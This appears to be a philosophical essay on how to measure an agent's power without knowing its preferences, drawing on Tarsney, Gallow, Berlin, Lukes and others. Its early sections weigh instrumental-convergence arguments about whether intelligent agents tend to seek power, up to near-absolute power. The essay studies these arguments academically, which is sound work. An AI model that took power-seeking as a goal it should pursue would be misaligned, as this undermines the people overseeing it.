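Suppose X lets an agent choose a library or a park, and Y gives it a library. Assume the agent is equally likely to prefer the library or the park, and is never indifferent between them. If it prefers the park, it chooses X. If it prefers the library, it can have one either way, so it picks between X and Y at random. Overall, it chooses X with probability 3/4. X includes the only option in Y, but this can't guarantee a higher probability, because the extra option may be useless to the agent.

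Interiority removes this possibility. Suppose Y gives a library, a park and a pool a 1/3 chance each, while X lets the agent choose one to have a 1/2 chance and gives the other two 1/4 each. Every agent that cares at all which one it gets will do better with X.

The permuted relations express the idea that an agent's power depends only on how much control it has over outcomes, not on which outcomes it can bring about. Pattanaik and Xu's axiom about single options expresses the same idea, and Sen could object here as well that it makes a position that allows only hopping equal to one that allows only walking. Tarsney treats the two positions alike because we don't know which the agent would prefer. When the outcomes on each menu are certain, permuted inclusion amounts to counting them, and a random agent is more likely to choose the longer menu.

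With lotteries, permuted inclusion becomes less reliable. Tarsney gives an example in which an agent can go up or down, and going down leads to a further choice between two lotteries:

| | Library | Park | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the library and the park, the lottery from going up becomes the first of the two lotteries from going down. By permuted inclusion, going down gives more power. But an agent goes up if it prefers the library to the park and down if it prefers the park, so going up and going down are equally likely. The second lottery from going down doesn't change this, because it helps only agents that would have gone down anyway.

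Permuted interiority avoids this. Suppose Y gives the library a probability of 0.6 and the other two outcomes 0.2 each. X starts with the park at 0.6 and the others at 0.2, but lets the agent add 0.1 to any one outcome by taking 0.05 from each of the others. Agents who much prefer the library to the park choose Y, and agents who prefer the park choose X. Agents who only slightly prefer the library also choose X, because they gain more from the extra control than they lose from the park being more likely than the library, so more preferences favour X than Y.

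### Whether power is useful by definition

Some of these results may seem trivial. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow argues that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively at no cost, it is a tautology that power is useful. Free birthday candles and a free ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes that intelligent machines will pursue either.

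Defining power as having more options avoids this problem, but Gallow thinks power is then less clearly useful. Choosing from a long menu takes effort, so it can be rational to prefer a short one. Other people may also resent someone who has more options than they do.

Tarsney points out that Gallow's first definition refers to the ends the agent actually has, while Tarsney's own relations don't. He admits that his proofs about inclusion and interiority are elementary, but gives two reasons the results matter. The first is that they bear on what an agent would give up for power. If X is better than Y by interiority, any agent that cares about the outcome will accept some small risk of a bad result to get X instead of Y.

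The other reason is that the relations cover more specific goals. A dead agent can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. A surviving agent can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others as well. Free information also never removes a lottery, because an agent can always act as if it hadn't learned anything. Tarsney thinks general-purpose resources such as money may expand an agent's options in every direction, but he regards this as more of an idealisation.

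This answer works better for interiority than for inclusion. A box of free candles gives an agent at least one new option, so it adds power by inclusion, and some agents would even take a small risk to get it. Gallow's joke therefore applies to inclusion. But candles don't add power by interiority, because a gain of that kind has to help with every goal. The permuted relations are even harder to dismiss as tautologies, since permuted inclusion looks as plausible as the others but fails the strict test.

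Gallow also warns against inferring that agents will pursue whatever would be useful to them. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest to pursue one. Tarsney's relations can reflect drawbacks like these only if we count them as part of the positions. A position that offers more control but rules out a quiet life doesn't include the position it replaces. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs like this, so inclusion and interiority will rarely rank the options.

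### Two positions that no ranking gets right

Could a better relation rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents would choose? Tarsney proves that none can. With four outcomes, say a library, a park, a pool and a museum, his proof compares these two positions:

- Option E lets the agent eliminate one outcome. The other three then have a probability of 1/3 each.
- Option B lets the agent boost one outcome to a probability of 1/2. The other three have a probability of 1/6 each.

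Suppose an agent finds one outcome worthless and the other three perfect. With E, it eliminates the worthless outcome and gets an expected utility of 1. With B, it makes one of the good outcomes more likely but still has a 1/6 chance of the worthless one, so its expected utility is 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome prefers B, because it gets 1/2 from B and 1/3 from E.

More generally, E is better for an agent if the agent values its second and third choices together more than its first and last choices together. Whether most agents are like this depends on the distribution of goals. Tarsney's assumptions exclude a distribution that contains only one of these two extreme kinds of agent, but they allow distributions arbitrarily close to such a distribution.

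We don't need to go that close. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, exactly half of all agents choose E. If we raise each utility to the ninth power, most outcomes are nearly worthless to most agents, and only about 4% choose E. If we then subtract each result from 1, most outcomes are nearly perfect, and about 96% choose E. All three distributions satisfy Tarsney's assumptions.

A complete ranking has to put E above B, put B above E or make them equal, and each choice gives the wrong prediction for some of these distributions. But complete rankings that don't use the agent's preferences still exist. Tarsney's example averages the highest probability the agent could give each event, where an event is any set of outcomes. For a single outcome, this probability is 1/3 with E and 1/2 with B. For two outcomes it is 2/3 with either, and for three it is 1 with E and 5/6 with B. The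 average over all 16 events is 31/48 for both. As a prediction, the tie would mean that agents are equally likely to choose either, which is true for evenly spread utilities and false for the other two distributions.

So Tarsney's theorem doesn't show that power is impossible to measure without preferences. It shows that no complete measure of this kind can predict choices for every distribution of goals he allows. Braham and Holler could accept this, because they agree that we need preferences to predict what people will do. But they would need some other reason to prefer one complete measure to the rest, and the measures from earlier sections disagree about E and B:

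| Measure | Option E | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Effectivity: can the agent rule out an outcome? | Yes | No |
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| POWER, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure, with each outcome as a goal | −1.17 bits | 0 bits |

Someone who mainly fears one disaster needs E, because it gives a guarantee, while someone with a single ambition needs B, which gives a better chance of any particular outcome. If we know nothing about what the agent wants, it's hard to see what could make one option simply the greater power.

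### Near-absolute power

The problem largely disappears if one of the positions gives the agent nearly complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent with absolute power can bring about anything it could from any other position, so we don't have to weigh one kind of control against another. It can eliminate whatever it fears and get whatever it most wants.

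Nobody is likely to have absolute power, and it may be impossible if we describe outcomes in enough detail. But small changes in the probabilities a position offers change its value only slightly, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose option N lets the agent choose any of the four outcomes and get it with probability 0.97, with a 0.01 chance of each of the others. The table shows how many agents would choose N over E and over B.

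| Distribution of goals | Choose N over B | Choose N over E |
|---|---|---|
| Most outcomes nearly worthless | 100% | Over 99.9% |
| Utilities spread evenly | 100% | Over 99.9% |
| Most outcomes nearly perfect | 100% | About 70% |

N is better than B by interiority, so every agent with goals chooses N over B. N doesn't quite include E, because E can reduce the probability of an outcome to zero and N can't. This matters to agents who want only to avoid one of the four outcomes, but none of them would lose more than 0.01 by choosing N over E.

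The comparison assumes that the agent is offered N without risk. If it has to risk something to get N, an agent that is easy to please has little reason to try, since E already gives it nearly everything it wants. Tarsney accepts that near-absolute power will tempt most agents only if their other prospects aren't already very good and the downsides of seeking it aren't very large. He thinks the usefulness of power may be a poor guide to what agents will do in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking more is often risky.

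Other people's wants also affect which lotteries an agent has. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all happen to want mushrooms and green peppers. They are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the rest would agree. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza at the same time as the others. If they wanted different toppings and stopped deferring, at most one of them could keep that power, even though the menu would be the same.

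## Whether an agent's power changes when its wants change

The deferential friends ordering a pizza would lose their power over it if the others' wants changed. A separate question is whether someone can gain or lose power when her own wants change. Suppose a prisoner can read or exercise in his cell but longs to walk by the sea. After some years the longing fades, and he wants only to read. If power is getting what one wants, he used to have none and now has as much as anyone, even though he is still locked in his cell.

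Philosophers know this argument best from debates about freedom. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin defended negative liberty, the absence of obstacles that other people put in one's way. In 1958 he described these as obstacles to fulfilling one's desires, but he later withdrew that wording because it would let people become freer by wanting less. Under the original wording, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), a perfectly contented slave would be free to realize all of her desires. Defenders of negative liberty therefore tend to define it as not being prevented from doing anything one *might* desire to do.

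One could also accept that the contented slave is free. Carter and Huseynli report in *Notes to Positive and Negative Liberty* that Berlin ascribed something like this view to St. Ambrose, Epictetus and Kant, though he was thinking more of the wise person's independence than of getting rid of desires. Berlin compared getting rid of desires to curing the pain of a wounded leg by cutting it off.

The same change of definition protects an account of power. Suppose a free person has six options, including the walk by the sea, and the prisoner has two. The POWER figures assume evenly spread rewards, as before.

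| | Gets what he or she wants | POWER | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner who wants the sea | No | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Prisoner who wants to read | Yes | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Free person who wants the sea | Yes | 0.86 | 2.58 bits |

Only the first column changes when the prisoner adapts. So the argument refutes accounts that use an agent's actual wants, such as Russell's definition and Schmidtchen and Steunenberg's "to get what you want". It doesn't refute accounts that use possible wants, such as Goldman's test, as long as the list of possible wants stays the same. But giving more weight to the goals people turn out to have, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, would let the prisoner's score rise.

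Dowding's definition is also vulnerable, because it holds the agent's own wants fixed. Under a unanimity rule, for example, Nora could quadruple her power by turning against a proposal she had supported.

But a change in wants can alter what other people can get someone to do. If a prisoner wants early release, a warden can get him to scrub floors by offering it. Once the prisoner stops caring about release, the offer no longer works, even though he still can't leave. On Emerson's account, the warden has lost power over him, at least until the warden realizes he could threaten to take away books the prisoner still cares about.

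### Flattering the doorkeeper

In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2011) uses Berlin's own argument against him. Berlin had compared freedom to having doors open, whether or not one wants to go through them. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut the doors. He argues that if it's absurd to think people can become free by adapting their wants to whichever doors are open, it's equally absurd to think they can become free by ingratiating themselves with the doorkeeper so that he leaves the doors open. Pettit concludes that people aren't free if their choices depend on somebody else's goodwill.

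We can test accounts of power with both arguments. Nora might adapt by coming to want whatever Ben and Cara want, or she might flatter them until they vote as she does.

| Account | Can adaptation raise her score? | Can flattery raise her score? |
|---|---|---|
| Success, with everyone's actual wants | Yes | Yes |
| Dowding's definition | Yes | No |
| Goldman's test | No | Yes |
| Penrose measure, Miller's guarantees | No | No |

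In Goldman's test, we suppose that Nora has different wants but that her colleagues stay as they are. She passes if they have become so fond of her that they would follow her whichever outcome she wanted. The Penrose measure and Miller's guarantees don't take her colleagues' actual inclinations into account, so her charm adds nothing to her power under either one.

The argument from ingratiation is weaker against accounts of power than against accounts of freedom. A royal favourite who can talk the king into anything is powerful by most people's standards, although the king could dismiss him tomorrow. The slave of an indulgent master likewise gets his way while the master is in the mood. It seems reasonable to say that both have power for the time being, and that the king and the master have power over whether they keep it. An account that holds other people's wants fixed captures only the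 power of the favourite and the slave, while one that requires guaranteed success captures only that of the king and the master.

### Wants that other people shape

The prisoner might have changed his own mind, or the warden might have drugged him. Neither changes his options, but drugging him is a use of power by the warden. Lukes made such cases central in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He distinguished winning an open conflict, which Dahl had studied, from keeping an issue off the agenda so that no open conflict occurs. He then added a third way of exercising power, shaping people's wants so that they have no grievance to raise, and suggested that this might be the supreme exercise of power.

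Suppose Cara owns the town's only newspaper, and it praises a new road until Nora and Ben want the road as much as she does. The three-member committee approves it unanimously. All the members are fully satisfied, and each has a Penrose measure of 1/2, as before. A researcher would find no conflict among them and nothing unusual in their levels of satisfaction.

In Braham's simpler example of the difficulty, a man hands his wallet to a robber who has threatened to shoot him. On one reading he has succeeded, because he wanted to live and he does. Braham concludes that judging success requires considering where a want comes from.

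If Cara had wanted a different road, her newspaper would have praised that one, and Nora and Ben would have voted for it. She therefore passes Goldman's test. Napel and Widgrén's comparison with a shadow outcome would also detect her influence, but only if we let Nora's and Ben's ideal points respond to hers. Their usual formula changes one player's ideal point and holds the rest fixed, so it leaves out power that works by changing what other players want.

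So we can find out that Cara shaped Nora and Ben's wants without knowing what is good for them. But we do need to know what is good for them to decide whether she exercised power over them in Lukes's 1974 sense, in which A exercises power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. Nora and Ben's stated wants can't settle whether the road is against their interests, since Cara produced those wants. Lukes therefore appealed to real interests, roughly what people would choose if they could judge for themselves, free of the other party's power.

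Critics object that somebody has to decide what those interests are. Lukes and Haglund take an example from the journalist Thomas Frank, who described working people in Kansas voting for policies that damaged their livelihoods. Republicans often presented the repeal of the estate tax as help for small farmers, but farms made up only a tiny percentage of the assets taxed, and the very rich gained most. Someone could answer that a Kansas voter may sincerely think inheritance taxes are unfair and care about that more than about money. An observer who calls the voter's material interests the real ones seems to have replaced the voter's values with his own.

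Berlin thought this reasoning was dangerous as well as presumptuous. It begins by dividing a person into a higher, rational self and a lower self ruled by passion. If some people are more rational than others, they may claim to know what the others' higher selves want. They can then force the others to obey and describe this as liberating them.

Lukes answered in the 2005 second edition of his book that talk of real interests doesn't require privileged access to the truth about how people should live. What we count as someone's interests depends on what we are trying to explain and on a framework we have to defend. He also thought observers could find evidence by watching what people do when the power over them weakens. He cited low-caste Indians who converted to other religions when they had the chance, which suggests that they had never fully accepted their place. Lukes and Haglund add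 that every conception of power is normatively loaded, including those that theorists present as purely analytical. They reject the hope that people with different moral views could share one neutral account of who has power.

Part of this answer works without any agreement about values. Suppose a farmer supports repealing a tax because he believes repeal will save his farm, but the farm was never going to be taxed. We can check the tax rules and establish that he is mistaken by his own standards. Whoever misled him has used power over him. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a voter who knows the facts and still supports repeal. To call his want a product of power, we must either take a view about what he ought to want or find some fault in how he came to want it.

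The philosopher John Christman takes the second course in his work on freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person's freedom depends on how they formed their desires, whatever those desires are for. A woman who follows her community's strict religious doctrines is unfree if others instilled her desire to do so through indoctrination or deceit. She is free if she had other reasonable options, knew about them and weighed them rationally, even if she prefers a subservient life.

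In the committee example, the result of this test depends on whether Nora heard the case against the road, not on whether the road is good for her. But everyone's values come partly from other people, and parents and teachers also shape wants without offering a full list of alternatives. So Christman needs to distinguish shaping from manipulation, and doing that neutrally may be as hard as identifying real interests.

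### Unable or unwilling

If Cara's newspaper had been so effective that Nora couldn't bring herself to vote against the road, we would naturally say that Nora had lost the power to vote no. For Braham and Holler, that would depend on whether she was unable to vote no or only very unwilling, because they remove an action from a person's game form if the person has a phobia of it, but not if the person just dislikes it.

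Braham and Holler compare a Robinson Crusoe who finds Wagner boring with one who has an Oedipal complex and associates Wagner with his father. They conclude that the bored Robinson has more power, because he can watch the opera and the other can't. But earlier in the essay, they use the same complex as an example of an aversion that leaves Robinson able to watch. Perhaps they have different degrees of distress in mind, since in the later passage memories of his father would leave him unable even to gather food and water. If so, whether he has the power to watch depends on how strong his aversion is.

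Napel and Widgrén describe two people who never take the lift when they can use the stairs. One is claustrophobic, and the other is keen on dieting and exercise. Braham and Holler's approach removes the lift from the first person's game form but keeps it in the second's. Napel and Widgrén reply that strong aversion and phobia lie on a continuum, so there is little basis for a model that abruptly switches from keeping the option to removing it.

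Napel and Widgrén also quote the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that he did not feel himself to be in the power of an enemy who passed him wearing a sword, even though Hume was unarmed, because the enemy's fear of the magistrate was "as strong a restraint as any of iron". They take Hume to have seen no point in separating mental from physical restraints. They add that even a chained enemy might escape and attack, so physical restraint is also a matter of probability.

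Braham and Holler name Hume as a philosopher who confused having power with using it. They could say that the enemy is able to kill Hume and chooses not to. This seems right, but the magistrate does limit the enemy's options, because the enemy can't expect to kill Hume and go unpunished. If we describe outcomes finely enough to include the punishment, and treat the magistrate's response as fixed, the law changes the enemy's game form, though he still has the power to kill Hume.

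The law poses a further problem for the claim that power depends only on the rules. Napel and Widgrén ask how Braham and Holler would treat the European Union Council's power to fine countries that break its budget rules. The question is whether an illegal move belongs in the game form or respect for the law is just another preference. The same question applies to Nora's committee. Vera's signature overturns a decision only because other people are willing to treat it as doing so, and the rule wouldn't give her any power if nobody wanted to follow it.

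Napel and Widgrén also argue that many constraints result from earlier choices. They imagine two equally skilful hockey players. One is tired on Saturdays because he spends Friday nights in a bar, and the other is unfocused on Wednesdays because he looks after his unruly children in the afternoon. Each is less able to affect the match on one day of the week because of what he wanted to do beforehand.

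This shows that wants can produce or destroy power, which Braham and Holler can accept. A woman who trains for a marathon because she wants to run it gains an ability that she keeps for a while even if she loses interest, so her want was a cause of the ability but not part of it.

### Where to draw the line

One possible test is whether the person would act if she had a strong enough reason. Some criminal lawyers have used a similar test for irresistible impulses, asking whether the accused would have done the same with a policeman at his elbow. We can apply the first test to Napel and Widgrén's two people and to a third who is merely nervous in lifts.

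| | Would take the lift if the stairs are open | Would take it for $100 | Would take it to reach a sick child when the stairs are closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen on exercise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nervous in lifts | No | No | Yes |
| Severely claustrophobic | No | No | No |

The test distinguishes the first person from the third, though the two ordinarily behave alike. But it gives a sliding scale rather than a sharp boundary, because there is always a slightly stronger reason to try. That supports Napel and Widgrén's claim about continuity, although the two ends of the scale still differ.

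Their own remedy, weighting situations by how likely they are, avoids a sudden jump, but the result depends on which situations we include. If the stairs are always open and nobody offers any money, all three people take the lift with probability zero, so the measure is the same for all three. To distinguish them, we have to include situations that may never arise, as Braham and Holler do when they ask what someone could do.

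The test also fails for a mother who would not hurt her child for any reward. By this criterion, she is as unable to hurt the child as the claustrophobic person is to take the lift, yet nobody thinks she lacks the strength or needs a cure.

We might separate these cases by asking whether the person would rather be rid of the obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver whose craving for cigarettes makes her turn towards the tobacconist's, although she knows the detour will probably make her miss a train to an important appointment. Nobody blocks the other road, but she longs to be free of the craving. The claustrophobic person may feel the same about her fear, while the mother is glad that she couldn't hurt her child.

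This criterion fits the examples well, but it is again open to the argument from adaptation, because the smoker's power would depend on which desires she wants to have. If she stops minding her craving, it no longer counts as an obstacle, and she gains the ability to drive past the tobacconist's without becoming any more likely to do it.

### The agent who can't come to want it

Conditional accounts define an agent's power by what would happen if the agent wanted something. They handle the case of the contented prisoner well, because the door would stop him if he wanted to leave. They have more trouble when the obstacle is the agent's inability to want something.

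Keith Lehrer's *Cans Without Ifs* (1968) describes a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets, which remind him of drops of blood. Nothing is wrong with his hand, so he would take one if he chose to. But his aversion prevents him from choosing to, so he still seems unable to take one. When we imagine him choosing a sweet, we imagine him without the aversion that stops him.

A conditional account also leaves Nora's power unchanged if Cara's newspaper makes her incapable of wanting the road to fail, even though Cara now controls how Nora will use that power. If Nora did want the road to fail, she would vote no, and she and Ben would defeat it whenever he also voted no.

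We could add a condition that the agent must be able to want the thing. Braham and Holler reply that we don't ordinarily apply the idea of ability to wants. But people do say that they can't bring themselves to want something, and Braham and Holler's own treatment of phobias depends on such an inability. The greater difficulty is that the new condition contains the word "able". If we explain it in the same way, an agent is able to want something if she would want it if she wanted to want it. We can then ask whether she is able to want to want it.

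Another way to repair the account is to leave the obstacle in place when we imagine the agent's wants changing. We give the man a motive for taking the sweet, such as a large prize, but we don't take away his aversion. If he still can't reach for it, he lacks the power. This brings back the test of a strong enough reason, with its sliding scale. It also requires some psychological facts about an agent, such as his fears, to stay fixed while others vary, and the game form doesn't determine which.

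### Planning, blaming and judging a society

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), Morriss offered a way to decide such questions by distinguishing ability from ableness. Someone has the ability to do something if she can do it when conditions are suitable, and the ableness if she can do it in the conditions she actually faces. A pianist with no piano has the ability to play but not the ableness.

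The contented prisoner has the ability to walk by the sea, since his legs work, but lacks the ableness because of the door. Learning to love his cell changes neither. If the claustrophobic person can ride in a lift when sedated, we can say that she has the ability but, on an ordinary day, lacks the ableness. The person who prefers exercise has both. This distinction is more informative than a single verdict on whether the lift belongs in someone's game form, though we must still decide whether a given fear counts as one of the conditions.

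Morriss argued that the right notion of power depends on what we need it for. People use the concept to plan what to do, to hold one another responsible and to judge a society. The cases in this debate look different depending on which of these purposes we have in mind.

For the purpose of planning, someone who is reliably unwilling to do something is no different from someone who is unable to do it. Hume wanted to know whether he could walk down the street safely, so it made no difference to him whether fear or a chain held his enemy back. Similarly, a manager who needs a parcel carried up in the lift has no use for either of Napel and Widgrén's two people if both are certain to refuse.

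When we assign responsibility, by contrast, it matters a great deal whether someone was unable or unwilling to act. If someone needs help on the top floor, the stairs are closed and the exercise enthusiast refuses to take the lift, we can blame him, because he could have gone. We would excuse the claustrophobic person if her fear really was too strong for her. Hume's enemy couldn't excuse sparing Hume's life by saying he was unable to kill him, and he wouldn't get any credit for sparing him either. If he did strike, he would be fully responsible. The difference between being unable and being unwilling can be a matter of degree here, since blame comes in degrees too.

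To judge a society, we have to ask what its members could do if they had different wants, including wants that its institutions discourage. Otherwise a slave-owner could improve his society's record by making his slaves content. We also have to ask where people's aversions come from. Suppose the women of a town never go out alone at night, one because she finds it dull and the rest because people have taught them since childhood to be terrified of it. No law keeps them at home, and they all do what they want. Although someone planning the night buses can treat the women alike, someone judging the town has to consider why each of them stays home.
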